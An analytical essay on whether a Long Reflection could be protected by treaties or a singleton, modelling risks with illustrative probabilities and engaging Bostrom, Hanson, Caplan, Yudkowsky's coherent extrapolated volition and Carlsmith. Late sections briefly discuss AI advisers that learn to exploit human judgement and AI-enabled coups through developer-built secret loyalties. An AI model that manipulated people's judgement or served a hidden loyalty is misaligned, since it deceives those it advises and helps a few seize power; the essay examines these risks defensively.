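Aird argues that if humanity reaches a Long Reflection, it will probably have learned on the way how to keep it safe. This doesn't depend on any particular treaty, and it is sound as a conditional argument. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity builds institutions capable of keeping risk low for a very long time. With them it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the reflection, and without them a 20 per cent chance, through luck or temporary measures. Humanity's overall chance of reaching the reflection is then 27 per cent, and it has those institutions in a third of the cases where it does. Learning that humanity had reached the reflection should therefore raise confidence that it has them from 10 to 33 per cent.

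Aird's argument doesn't make arrival any more likely. The chance of arriving with the right institutions is 9 per cent whether or not anyone notices the connection. On these figures, the argument is more reassuring when arrival is less likely. If the chance of arriving by luck were 1 per cent instead of 20, arrival would be excellent evidence of good institutions, since about 91 per cent of the successful cases would involve them. But humanity's overall chance of arriving would fall from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent.

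The argument also depends on what counts as reaching the reflection. If humanity must first achieve existential security, then it has good answers by definition, and the difficulty moves to the earlier stage. If people need only survive the present dangers and begin to deliberate, they may have got there by luck, without having good answers.

Luck of that kind would be quite common, since on Ord's estimate humanity survives a dangerous century five times out of six. Suppose people think it equally likely that the risk is one in six per century or that it is practically zero. One safe century should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to about 55 per cent. They should then put the chance of lasting another ten centuries at about 62 per cent, far short of the 90 per cent that a moderate risk budget requires.

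People may also have survived by means that don't last. A commenter on Hanson's criticism imagined that after misaligned AI systems had caused a global catastrophe, the American and Chinese governments would agree to a moratorium lasting decades. Fear might sustain such an agreement while people remembered the disaster, but most of the reflection would come long after the last witness had died. It would be more reassuring if humanity began the reflection under agreements that had already survived several changes of government and the arrival of a dangerous new technology, and under which serious cheating had been detected in time.

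## What a singleton would solve and what it would leave

To stop all but one in 950 attempts over a thousand years, a treaty would need inspectors almost everywhere, a force stronger than any member's, and a body to settle disputes about what the rules forbid. It would be hard to say whether such a world still had many powers at the top or only one.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) borrows the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

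A world government is the most familiar form of singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes this as all humankind united under one political authority, which has arguably never existed. Such a government could be a democratic republic or a dictatorship. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

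A singleton might not have a central office. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their values together as one agency. He also imagines a moral code whose followers favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. The code would be a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions.

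All these forms can solve global coordination problems, but they may have little else in common. A singleton can contain a huge variety of people and groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might act only as a "subtle enforcer" that guaranteed security and otherwise went almost unnoticed.

By this definition, a strong enough agreement between states is already a singleton. To prevent defection reliably, its members must together be able to defeat any one of them that tries to leave or build a rival force. To keep anyone from claiming other star systems, they must control who gets nearly all the territory humanity could ever have. They must also raise money for inspectors. Bostrom counts the subtle enforcer as a singleton even though it would leave most of life alone, so an agreement about probes and pathogens can't be ruled out for leaving most of life alone and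 therefore not controlling its "major features".

The third and fourth premises of the feasibility argument treat separate powers and a singleton as alternatives, but a defender who answers the third premise by proposing much stronger treaties has probably proposed a singleton. That defender must then deal with the fifth premise, about the singleton's values. The choice is therefore partly about how a singleton forms and how much it controls. States that negotiate a singleton can limit its powers in advance, which a conqueror has little reason to do.

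The definition also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed nearby. One group of settlers who escaped could therefore end both the singleton and the reflection it was protecting.

### What it would remove

In the game with five equal powers, breaking the reflection was worth 0.25 and completing it was worth 0.3, so a power had reason to wait only if it trusted the others to wait too. A singleton that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would cut the value of breaking to 0.0025. Even if all four rivals tried to break the reflection, there would be a 96 per cent chance that they all failed, so waiting would still be worth about 0.29. A power would therefore do better to wait whether or not it trusted the others.

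Enforcement would do less to restrain an impatient power. A power that discounted the future by more than about 0.5 per cent a year would value the distant reward at less than the 0.0025 it could expect from an attempt now. To deter such a power, the singleton would also need to punish failed attempts immediately.

Bostrom expects a singleton to end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. He takes the prediction of such a race from a model by Hanson, who nevertheless opposes the kind of world government that could stop it.

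A secure singleton would also remove the motive for pre-emption, since no rival could impose a dictatorship first. But the fear of such a dictatorship might be worse than ever while the singleton was forming. Bostrom warns that one nation creating a singleton by force could be dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, and that trying to prevent a singleton could be dangerous too. A state that expected to have no say in the singleton might attack before it was fully formed.

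The unilateralist's curse would disappear because only the singleton could act. If 100 independent actors each had a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful act, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would carry it out. With an equally reliable singleton, the chance would be 1 per cent. On these figures, even a singleton that was wrong half the time would be an improvement on the 100 actors.

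But over a thousand years, even one body has many chances to be wrong. If it reconsidered the act every 20 years, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of permitting the act at some point. To stay within a 10 per cent risk budget, it could wrongly permit the act in no more than about one decision in 475. That is demanding, but 100 separate actors who reconsidered equally often would each need an error rate 100 times lower.

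### How it could fail from the inside

A singleton would have nobody to correct its errors. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to countries that do better. A bad singleton would lack all these protections. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He also expects voters to know even less about its decisions than about those of national governments.

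Rivalry between states protects a civilisation against one ruler's excessive caution. In the 1480s the king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, but Columbus later found backers in Spain. In the 1430s the Chinese court ended the voyages of its treasure fleets, which had sailed as far as East Africa, and China had no second court that could continue them. But rivalry also lets anyone with a reckless plan look for another sponsor, which a reflection has to prevent.

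Hanson describes a slower kind of failure in *Will World Government Rot?*. Some systems innovate and grow over time while others decay and die, and he suggests that global governance may increase decay in the whole world system. During a reflection, this decay could be hard to see. Serious attempts to launch a probe might be decades apart, so inspectors could become careless or corrupt long before anyone tested them. Regular mock attempts would help if someone other than the inspectors ran them.

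In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson concludes that he had overlooked a more worrying possibility, a world government that is competent but has bad values. Such a government could pursue the wrong goals indefinitely, whereas an incompetent one might collapse and give people another chance.

A coup would also be more tempting against a singleton than against any government today, because the winners would control the whole world. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, about half of which succeeded. Assuming about 140 states in an average year, that is roughly one successful coup per state every 40 years, although some countries had many and others none. If every successful coup ended the reflection, they would need to be about 250 times rarer under a singleton to keep the risk over a thousand years within 10 per cent. The required reduction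 may be smaller, since some new rulers would keep the old rules.

The singleton could also change without a coup. Officials retire, and their successors may care less about the inquiry. If each generation of 25 years had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning it, the chance that at least one generation did so in a thousand years would be about 33 per cent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, which would give people something to compare their rulers with. But those societies could differ only as long as the singleton allowed it.

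### Whether it could last

Regimes that tried to control nearly everything have so far been short-lived, ending through military defeat or succession. Nazi rule in Germany ended in military defeat after twelve years, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed much of the control they inherited. The economist Bryan Caplan studied such regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, draws on his work.

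Caplan doesn't take much comfort from this record. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession. But as long as freer countries exist, such a regime must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would face neither problem. He therefore considers the main political danger to be movement towards world government, and the main technological danger to be any technology that makes succession easier.

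In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. This is a guess about the future in general, including futures in which no world government emerges. The chance would be higher if humanity set out to build one. For example, if there is a 25 per cent chance that any world government emerges in that time, Caplan's figure implies that one that did emerge would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian and lasting. That alone would be twice a 10 per cent risk budget.

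A world with no central control has its own dangers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Eventually nearly everyone farmed, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

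Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government might ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage. Strong coordination between many powers might do the same by agreement. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its competitors did. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future if none of these held, so the chance that it fails to choose is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 70 per cent chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21 per cent.

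A Long Reflection would need one of the first two conditions even if the third held. Strong defences might let a community keep its values without conquering anyone, but they would not stop that community from launching a probe to an unclaimed galaxy.

Technology could make either of them last much longer than past institutions. Assadi considers AGI systems, like the treaty enforcers MacAskill imagined, and medicine that stopped ageing, which would let the same leaders stay in office indefinitely.

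Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) go further in *AGI and Lock-In*, arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution could check each new AI system against its founding values before giving it any authority. If it also had enough power to defeat every outsider, most of the causes that ended earlier regimes would be gone.

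Their argument is about what would be possible, and it assumes people could build AI systems that reliably kept the intended goals. If they are right, a thousand years would be a modest target. An institution with a constant yearly risk and an expected life of a million years would have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within a thousand years.

The same methods would preserve a tyranny just as well. Past rulers' failure to make their power last has harmed good governments but helped the subjects of bad ones. Almost all the risk from a nearly permanent singleton would come at its founding. With a risk budget of 10 per cent, the founders would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that they were creating a good singleton, because they couldn't correct a mistake later.

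They might reduce this danger by starting with a weaker arrangement and making it permanent only after a trial. But a hundred-year trial with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 would itself use about half of a 10 per cent risk budget. A trial would also give patient plotters a good reason to behave well until it was over.

### A singleton that blocks only irreversible acts

The least intrusive singleton would enforce only Aird's short list. It would stop people from launching probes or releasing deadly pathogens, but leave schools, medicine and ordinary politics to existing governments. People could argue for any way of life and try most of them. Such a singleton would have fewer ways to do harm than a full world government, and its founders would have fewer questions to settle in advance.

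Even a narrow rule can require broad surveillance, depending on how easily someone could prepare the forbidden act in secret. If an interstellar probe needed a large factory and a rare fuel, inspectors could watch just a few hundred sites, but they might have to watch almost everyone if a deadly pathogen could be made in a spare room with common chemicals.

States would need what Bostrom, in a passage Nielsen quotes, calls "real-time surveillance and interception" to leave the semi-anarchic default condition through better policing. In the same 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would interpret the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He was examining what safety might require if destructive technology became very easy to use, and he did not recommend building the system now.

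Even very accurate software would give the officers a great deal of power over innocent people. In a world of 8 billion people, software that wrongly flagged one in a million each day would produce 8,000 false alarms daily, or about 2.9 million a year. If there were ten real plots a year, only about one alarm in 290,000 would be real. Officers who had to treat every alarm as a possible catastrophe could search almost anyone they liked.

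Nielsen hopes that surveillance could be "provably beneficial", so that a liberal society could protect itself without giving up its values. One can imagine DNA synthesizers that check each order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, without revealing harmless orders to anyone. This would work well if making a weapon always required such a machine, but it would do little about a method that needed only ordinary tools.

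The minimal singleton would also have to protect its own supremacy, so it must be able to defeat the largest army on Earth, even if that army's commanders have no interest in space or pathogens. Someone must also decide whether a new technology belongs on the list. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would micromanage and expand its powers as large human bureaucracies tend to do. That is fair for a machine designed to resist this tendency. With a human staff, the risk seems considerable, since people with the power to intercept a probe could also use it against an opposition leader.

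### Whether enforcement would spoil the reflection

Even if the singleton works as intended, Larks, who set out to find weaknesses in MacAskill's plan, argues that an enforced pause could make people worse at finding the truth. Groups that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in war, and companies that misjudge their customers lose business. Without such pressures, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe, or because believers stigmatise anyone who disagrees. If the economy also stopped growing, people could become richer only at one another's expense. Larks expects them to put more effort into politics and produce moral propaganda to support their own claims.

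Larks admits that the plan doesn't clearly prohibit growth, though a ban on interstellar settlement would eventually limit resources. A thousand years is probably too short for that limit to matter much. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 460 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and more than 1,500 years to equal the Sun's whole output. People could keep growing richer if the singleton let them use the rest of the solar system, although it would then have many more launch sites to inspect.

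It is also unclear how much competition helps with moral questions. An army can win a war for an unjust cause, and a profitable company can mistreat its workers. Larks replies that practical problems teach habits of careful thought, which people can then use in moral philosophy. Those habits probably help, but not reliably. Aristotle lived among competing city-states that were often at war, and he still defended slavery.

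MacAskill proposes fairly free migration as a check on moral error, since people tend to leave bad societies for better ones. Larks points out that a society might attract migrants by relying on its neighbours. For example, a society with almost no children might be pleasant to live in only because others raised the next generation. Migration is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of how good a society is.

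Larks also mentions Japan, which closed itself to most foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, produced no great advance. That is too harsh, since the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, a basic tool of algebra, about as early as anyone in Europe. Still, Japan fell far behind in industry. Its isolation ended only after American warships arrived in 1853, and under a singleton there would be no foreign power to send them.

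This makes Hanson's main objection more serious. He thinks people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the regime might continue forever. With an 80 per cent threshold, just over a fifth of voters could keep everyone else on Earth. Each extra year would count as a success in the survival formula, although humanity would never act on anything it had learned.

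A minimal singleton would weaken the first part of this objection. Hanson's world is static because his list of changes to prevent is long, but people under the short list would still see their technology, customs and politics change. *For A Deep Reflection* defends a similarly limited version, and its central idea is simply to think before making decisions of cosmic significance. Even so, forty generations who had never been allowed to leave the solar system might well come to think that nobody should.

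Founders could deal with the veto by having the restrictions lapse unless a large majority renewed them. A minority could then no longer prolong the reflection, but it could end it, which would make ending too early more likely. If the restrictions came up for renewal every hundred years, each of the nine votes before the end would need about a 99 per cent chance of passing to keep the total risk of ending early within 10 per cent. A single expiry date after a thousand years would avoid those votes, but the officials who had to give up their power on that date would command the only force able to make them.

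## How a singleton could come to have suitable values

Officials who command the only force on Earth will give it up on the agreed date only if they want to. Whether the reflection led to anything would depend on their values, which the founders would have to choose before the inquiry began. This is the circularity in the fifth premise, since the guardian needs from the start the values that the reflection is supposed to discover.

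Requiring a singleton to have the right values before the Long Reflection begins is circular only if those are the same values the reflection is meant to discover. They may not be, because a singleton might be able to protect the inquiry without knowing what it will conclude.

### Decisions that come too early

Stocker thinks the problem extends beyond the singleton's values, because a global government and enhanced minds might also have to come before the reflection that was meant to judge them. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution. People might later regret what they did to reach the reflection, as many now regret damage to the environment.

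Early decisions could also bias the people who review them later. Stocker suspects that the philosophers of the reflection would defend whatever their society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery. He imagines a case in which humanity could reach the reflection only by creating trillions of conscious AI minds during machine learning and then destroying them. Philosophers who owed their comfort to this would have a strong motive to conclude that such minds don't matter.

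The objection that people would be deciding too early applies to any starting point, including the present one. About 200 states already divide the world, and nobody chose that arrangement after long reflection. Refusing to build a world government is also an early decision, to keep those states for now. Coming early therefore can't by itself make a decision wrong. An early decision is dangerous if later generations can't undo it, or if it changes how they judge it. A world police force with narrow powers and a fixed term might avoid both dangers. A programme to edit citizens' genes for obedience would change how they judged it, so few of them would ask doctors to reverse the edits, even if every edit were reversible.

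### Whether suitable values are neutral

The standard reply to this circularity is that the singleton needs only suitable values. It must protect the inquiry, leave its outcome open, tolerate dissent and yield to the result. Nobody could apply these seemingly procedural rules without making moral judgements.

Protecting the inquiry assumes that its results will be worth the wait. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live has little reason to accept this. The singleton must also decide how much harm it may do. Suppose 1,000 settlers leave without permission and have a 5 per cent chance of reaching and claiming a distant galaxy, and the only way to stop them is to destroy their ship. A singleton that never fired would not protect the reflection for long. To decide when to fire, it needs a view on how to weigh 1,000 lives against a small risk to everyone's future.

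Leaving the outcome open is not neutral either, because the singleton must still decide what to permit in the meantime. For example, people kill tens of billions of animals for food every year. If the singleton allowed this for a thousand years while philosophers debated it, the delay would harm the animals. Banning meat would settle the question for everyone who eats it.

Tolerance of dissent is a liberal value, and many traditions have punished blasphemy. People outside the liberal tradition could still accept one defence of it, which is that a society that forbids criticism of an idea will struggle to discover that the idea is false. But that defence covers only argument, so it doesn't settle whether a critic of the reflection may publish the design of a probe or recruit a crew for a launch.

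The hardest requirement for a singleton may be to accept the result of the reflection, because that result may look monstrous. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Rejecting every shocking conclusion would therefore block moral progress, but a singleton that accepted every conclusion would commit an atrocity if the inquiry went badly wrong.

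Suitable values are therefore moral commitments, but few in number, and people who disagree about nearly everything else could accept them for different reasons. A believer and an atheist, for example, might both support an open inquiry because each expects it to confirm their own view. A short list is also less likely to contain a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each item has an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, a list of ten has less than a 3 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a list of four has about a 24 per cent chance. Even 24 per cent would be poor odds for rules that nobody could amend, which favours Ord's softer, reversible kind of commitment.

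### Who takes part

An inquiry also needs a rule about whose views count, and the rule may determine the answer. Eight billion people could each have a vote. Animals can't argue or vote, so somebody would have to speak for them. Digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) might argue better than anyone, but if each also had a vote, a developer might be able to control half the votes by copying one mind eight billion times.

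If the founders exclude digital minds that are conscious, the participants in the reflection might spend a thousand years debating justice while ruling over a population without rights. Including digital minds that aren't conscious would mean that whoever owns the most computers can control the result by running the most minds. Which beings matter morally is also one of the main questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

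In Yudkowsky's plan, a superintelligent machine would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He considered having the machine carry out each individual's wishes separately, but infants made him hesitate. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a machine that faithfully developed the infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would not recognise. If the machine starts with humanity's shared wishes, people can later choose to have each individual's wishes carried out separately, whereas starting with separate wishes would give them no means of changing the rule together.

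A rule that counts only human wishes could still protect animals if it weighted those wishes by their strength. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's plan, even a small group that strongly opposed cruelty should prevail, since most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them. Suppose 95 per cent of people want to keep farming animals with a strength of 1, and 5 per cent oppose it with a strength of 30. The opponents win by 1.5 to 0.95. But the sum doesn't include the animals' own suffering, so they would have no protection if no human cared about them.

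Founders could forbid cruelty to animals and to any digital mind that might be conscious, but give neither a vote until the inquiry had made progress. They could also limit the copying of digital minds, so that nobody could create a majority that way. This seems a sensible compromise, but the founders would still be taking a moral position. They would be assuming that preventing possible suffering justifies some burden on beings who certainly can suffer, and they would be restricting how digital minds may reproduce before those minds have had any say.

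### Giving the singleton a procedure

Founders who don't trust their own list of values could give the singleton a procedure for finding out what is valuable, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Arbital's example is an ancient Greek who has to instruct a superintelligence. If he told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, he would ruin the future. He would do better with an instruction that could correct his mistakes.

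Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the best-known procedure of this kind. He uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person would choose with better knowledge and judgement. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is box B. The machine would extend this to harder questions by predicting what each living person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wished they were, and had matured further together with others. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

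Yudkowsky describes three things that should weaken the authority of a prediction about what a person would want: spread, which is uncertainty in the prediction; muddle, which is contradiction among the person's wishes; and distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as they are now. He also thought at first that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The machine would then have good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

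This asymmetry would suit a singleton guarding a Long Reflection, whose main task is to forbid a few acts. But while revising the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the machine's first instructions, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace those instructions with better ones.

A procedure may also be easier for rivals to accept than a list of values. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to measure it, while neither would accept the other's number or a compromise. Arbital's account adds that people will find it easier to agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will recommend. If the singleton's founders adopted a procedure that favoured nobody in advance, their rivals would have less reason to fight over who built the singleton.

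Yudkowsky admits that somebody still has to choose the procedure: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also admits that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after the machine had improved their judgement, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He won't forbid this in advance, because programmers who fixed the outcome would in effect have taken over the world.

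As a safeguard, he considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also shut the machine down before the final launch, but they could not steer it. He would allow them about three attempts at a definition, since with many more they could keep trying until they got the future they preferred. The Last Judge is a reasonable check on gross errors, but might misjudge subtler questions, as an American of 1800 might if shown the year 2000.

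A small flaw in the procedure could be disastrous. In a model that Bostrom proposed for moral uncertainty, representatives of different views bargain with one another, and if they can't agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide everything. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this lottery could give 1 per cent of participants power over the rest. Suppose the 1 per cent sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each victim, while any other winner would create a future worth at most +1. To an ordinary participant, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Everyone else would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in the universe in return for a promise to do no harm.

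Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not fit to carry out the plan. Arbital's account recommends against attempting it with the first advanced AI, which should have a much simpler task, such as removing the immediate danger. This is consistent with the case for suitable values, since a machine that only kept the peace would not need to know what people would ultimately want.

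### Keeping the judgement with people

MacAskill's alternative gives AI systems a smaller role, in which they supply arguments and people judge them. In the interview passages that MichaelA collected, MacAskill added that the systems might create new moral experiences for people to learn from, and that people might hand over decisions gradually. A mistake in the systems' instructions would be less likely to determine the whole future, because people could reject a bad argument. The plan doesn't specify which people would decide, or what would stop them from using the singleton for their own benefit.

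The traditional answer is a constitution that divides power. Suppose seven separately chosen bodies each hold a key, any use of force requires four keys, and each body has a 10 per cent chance of falling into bad hands. If those chances are independent, the chance that four or more keys are in bad hands is only about 0.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single ruler. But a movement popular enough to win all seven appointments would defeat this safeguard, and so would an engineer who secretly copied the keys.

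A constitution can restrain a government today partly because soldiers may refuse illegal orders and other countries may shelter the opposition. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, and it might not need many soldiers. Its limits would have to be built into its weapons and machines so that, for example, an order given without all four required keys had no effect.

### If careful thought has no single result

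All these arrangements assume that careful thought leads to a particular conclusion. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of them would value. He doubts that anyone can say which version is the ideal one.

In one of his examples, a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would believe it had shown her the truth, but for now she regards it as a kind of brainwashing. More information doesn't settle which opinion is right, since she already knows what the book would do to her.

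A person could let her present wishes determine which version of herself is ideal, but those wishes may conflict, and she might choose wrongly. If she lets the ideal version choose, the reasoning is circular, as if a committee tried to choose a voting system by voting under the best system. The order of her experiences may also affect her values, so two equally careful lives could end in different ones. A vastly more intelligent version of her might devote itself to something she could not understand, and she would have no way to tell whether it had become wise or gone mad.

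If Carlsmith is right, reflection might not produce a single result for the singleton to yield to. MacAskill hoped for convergence, and said that without it he would be more suspicious of the idea that there was a fact to discover. Carlsmith allows that much agreement may remain. Different ideal versions of a person might want different futures, but nearly all would reject one devoted to torturing cats. Such agreement could rule out the worst futures, but it wouldn't be enough to decide how to use ten trillion galaxies.

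Founders could look for such agreement by letting several groups reflect separately. If five groups that began with different beliefs reached the same conclusion, that conclusion would be less likely to depend on which books their members had read first. If they disagreed, the singleton should not treat any one group's answer as final. The groups would have to be kept separate, because five groups that consulted the same AI advisers might all make the same mistake.

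### If the reflection is corrupted from within

People could also agree for bad reasons. Wei Dai worries that human values may not be safe in conditions very unlike those that formed them. Great power or irresistible entertainment could change what people want without giving them a reason to want it. AI advisers could do similar damage by accident. If developers train an adviser to produce arguments that people accept, it may learn to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Somebody could also train an adviser to do this on purpose, a danger that the *Long Reflection Reading List* puts under the heading "values hijack".

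The guardians could test advisers on factual questions with known answers, assigning them the true or false side at random. Suppose an adviser convinces 80 per cent of listeners when it defends the truth and 70 per cent when it defends a falsehood. A listener who began undecided and was convinced should be only about 53 per cent confident that the adviser is right. If the adviser convinced just 20 per cent when defending a falsehood, the listener could be 80 per cent confident. The guardians could not run this test on ethical questions, because nobody has a list of known answers to them. They would have to assume that if it is hard to argue convincingly for a falsehood in physics, it is also hard in moral philosophy.

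This kind of failure is especially dangerous with an obedient singleton. The reflection could last its full term without anyone launching a probe, and the singleton would then carry out people's strong consensus as its founders intended, even if they had reached it for bad reasons. To prevent this, the singleton would have to judge whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, which would require a theory of good reasoning in addition to its four procedural values. Philosophers disagree about that too. A less ambitious safeguard would be to carry out the conclusions slowly, starting with whatever is easiest to undo, so that a later generation could still object.

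### Who would end up in control

A good procedure helps only if the people who create the singleton adopt it. These people are unlikely to be typical of humanity, because those who most want to rule will try hardest to do so. Suppose 5 per cent of possible founders would use a singleton for cruel or purely selfish ends, and that each of them is ten times as likely to gain control as any other possible founder, because they try harder and accept fewer limits. The chance that the founder is one of them is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent.

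Longer thought might not improve such people. In a 2024 post, David Althaus names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as two kinds of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection. Someone who is cruel out of ignorance may stop after learning what the victims feel, but a sadist may already know this and enjoy it. A sadist who founded a singleton would have no interest in the result of an open inquiry. A fanatic in that position may sincerely want to do good and still refuse to consider that their doctrine could be wrong, and so would see no reason to hold such an inquiry.

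New technology might make it easier for such a person to take power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn of "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Making AI obedient would not remove this danger, because an obedient AI would also serve a dictator.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might seize power. Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that check. A head of state might have systems built to be openly loyal to him alone, a developer might build in a secret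 loyalty, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

Speed would make this harder to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the past century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a much riskier course. The founders of a singleton might have to write its constitution under similar pressure.

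Much of the protection would therefore have to be in place early. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keep advanced AI available to many parties, and make the politicians and company heads in charge of it more accountable. They also think some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research, and countries that don't yet know who will win have more reason to accept them. But wide access also increases the number of actors who could end the reflection.

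### Comparing the two routes

Whether to risk creating a singleton depends on how well an agreement between separate powers would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an agreement has a 50 per cent chance of being reached and then a 1 in 1,000 risk of failing each year. The overall chance that it protects the reflection for a thousand years is 0.5 × 0.999^1,000, or about 18 per cent. If all failures are equally bad, a singleton is better when its chance of having suitable values and keeping them is above 18 per cent.

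But a bad singleton could be much worse than a broken agreement. Let a successful reflection be worth 1 and an ordinary failure 0, and let a bad singleton be worth −L. If A is the agreement's chance of success and p is the singleton's, the singleton has the higher expected value when p − L(1 − p) is greater than A, which means:

p > (A + L)/(1 + L)

If a bad singleton is as much worse than ordinary failure as success is better, L is 1 and the threshold rises from 18 to 59 per cent. The table gives the threshold for other values of L, assuming a 50 per cent chance of reaching an agreement.

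| Yearly risk under the agreement | Agreement succeeds | Singleton needed above, L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 7% | 7% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 18% | 59% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 45% | 73% | 95% |

If a singleton with bad values would be very bad, even a weak agreement is a better bet than a singleton whose founders are only 90 per cent sure its values are good.

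Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a singleton's founders mean well, a 70 per cent chance that they then choose suitable values, and an 80 per cent chance that those values last a thousand years. The singleton's overall chance of success is then about 34 per cent, above the 18 per cent threshold but well below 59 per cent. If many states negotiated the singleton openly, this would mainly raise the chance that the founders mean well, since no single ambitious person would control the founding.

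The comparison so far overrates the agreement, because it treats every failed agreement as an ordinary failure. If separate powers can't protect the reflection, one of them may conquer the others and impose a bad singleton anyway. Suppose half of all failures end that way. With L at 1, the agreement's expected value falls from 0.18 to about −0.22. The singleton then needs only about a 39 per cent chance of success to be the better choice, so 34 per cent is slightly too low.

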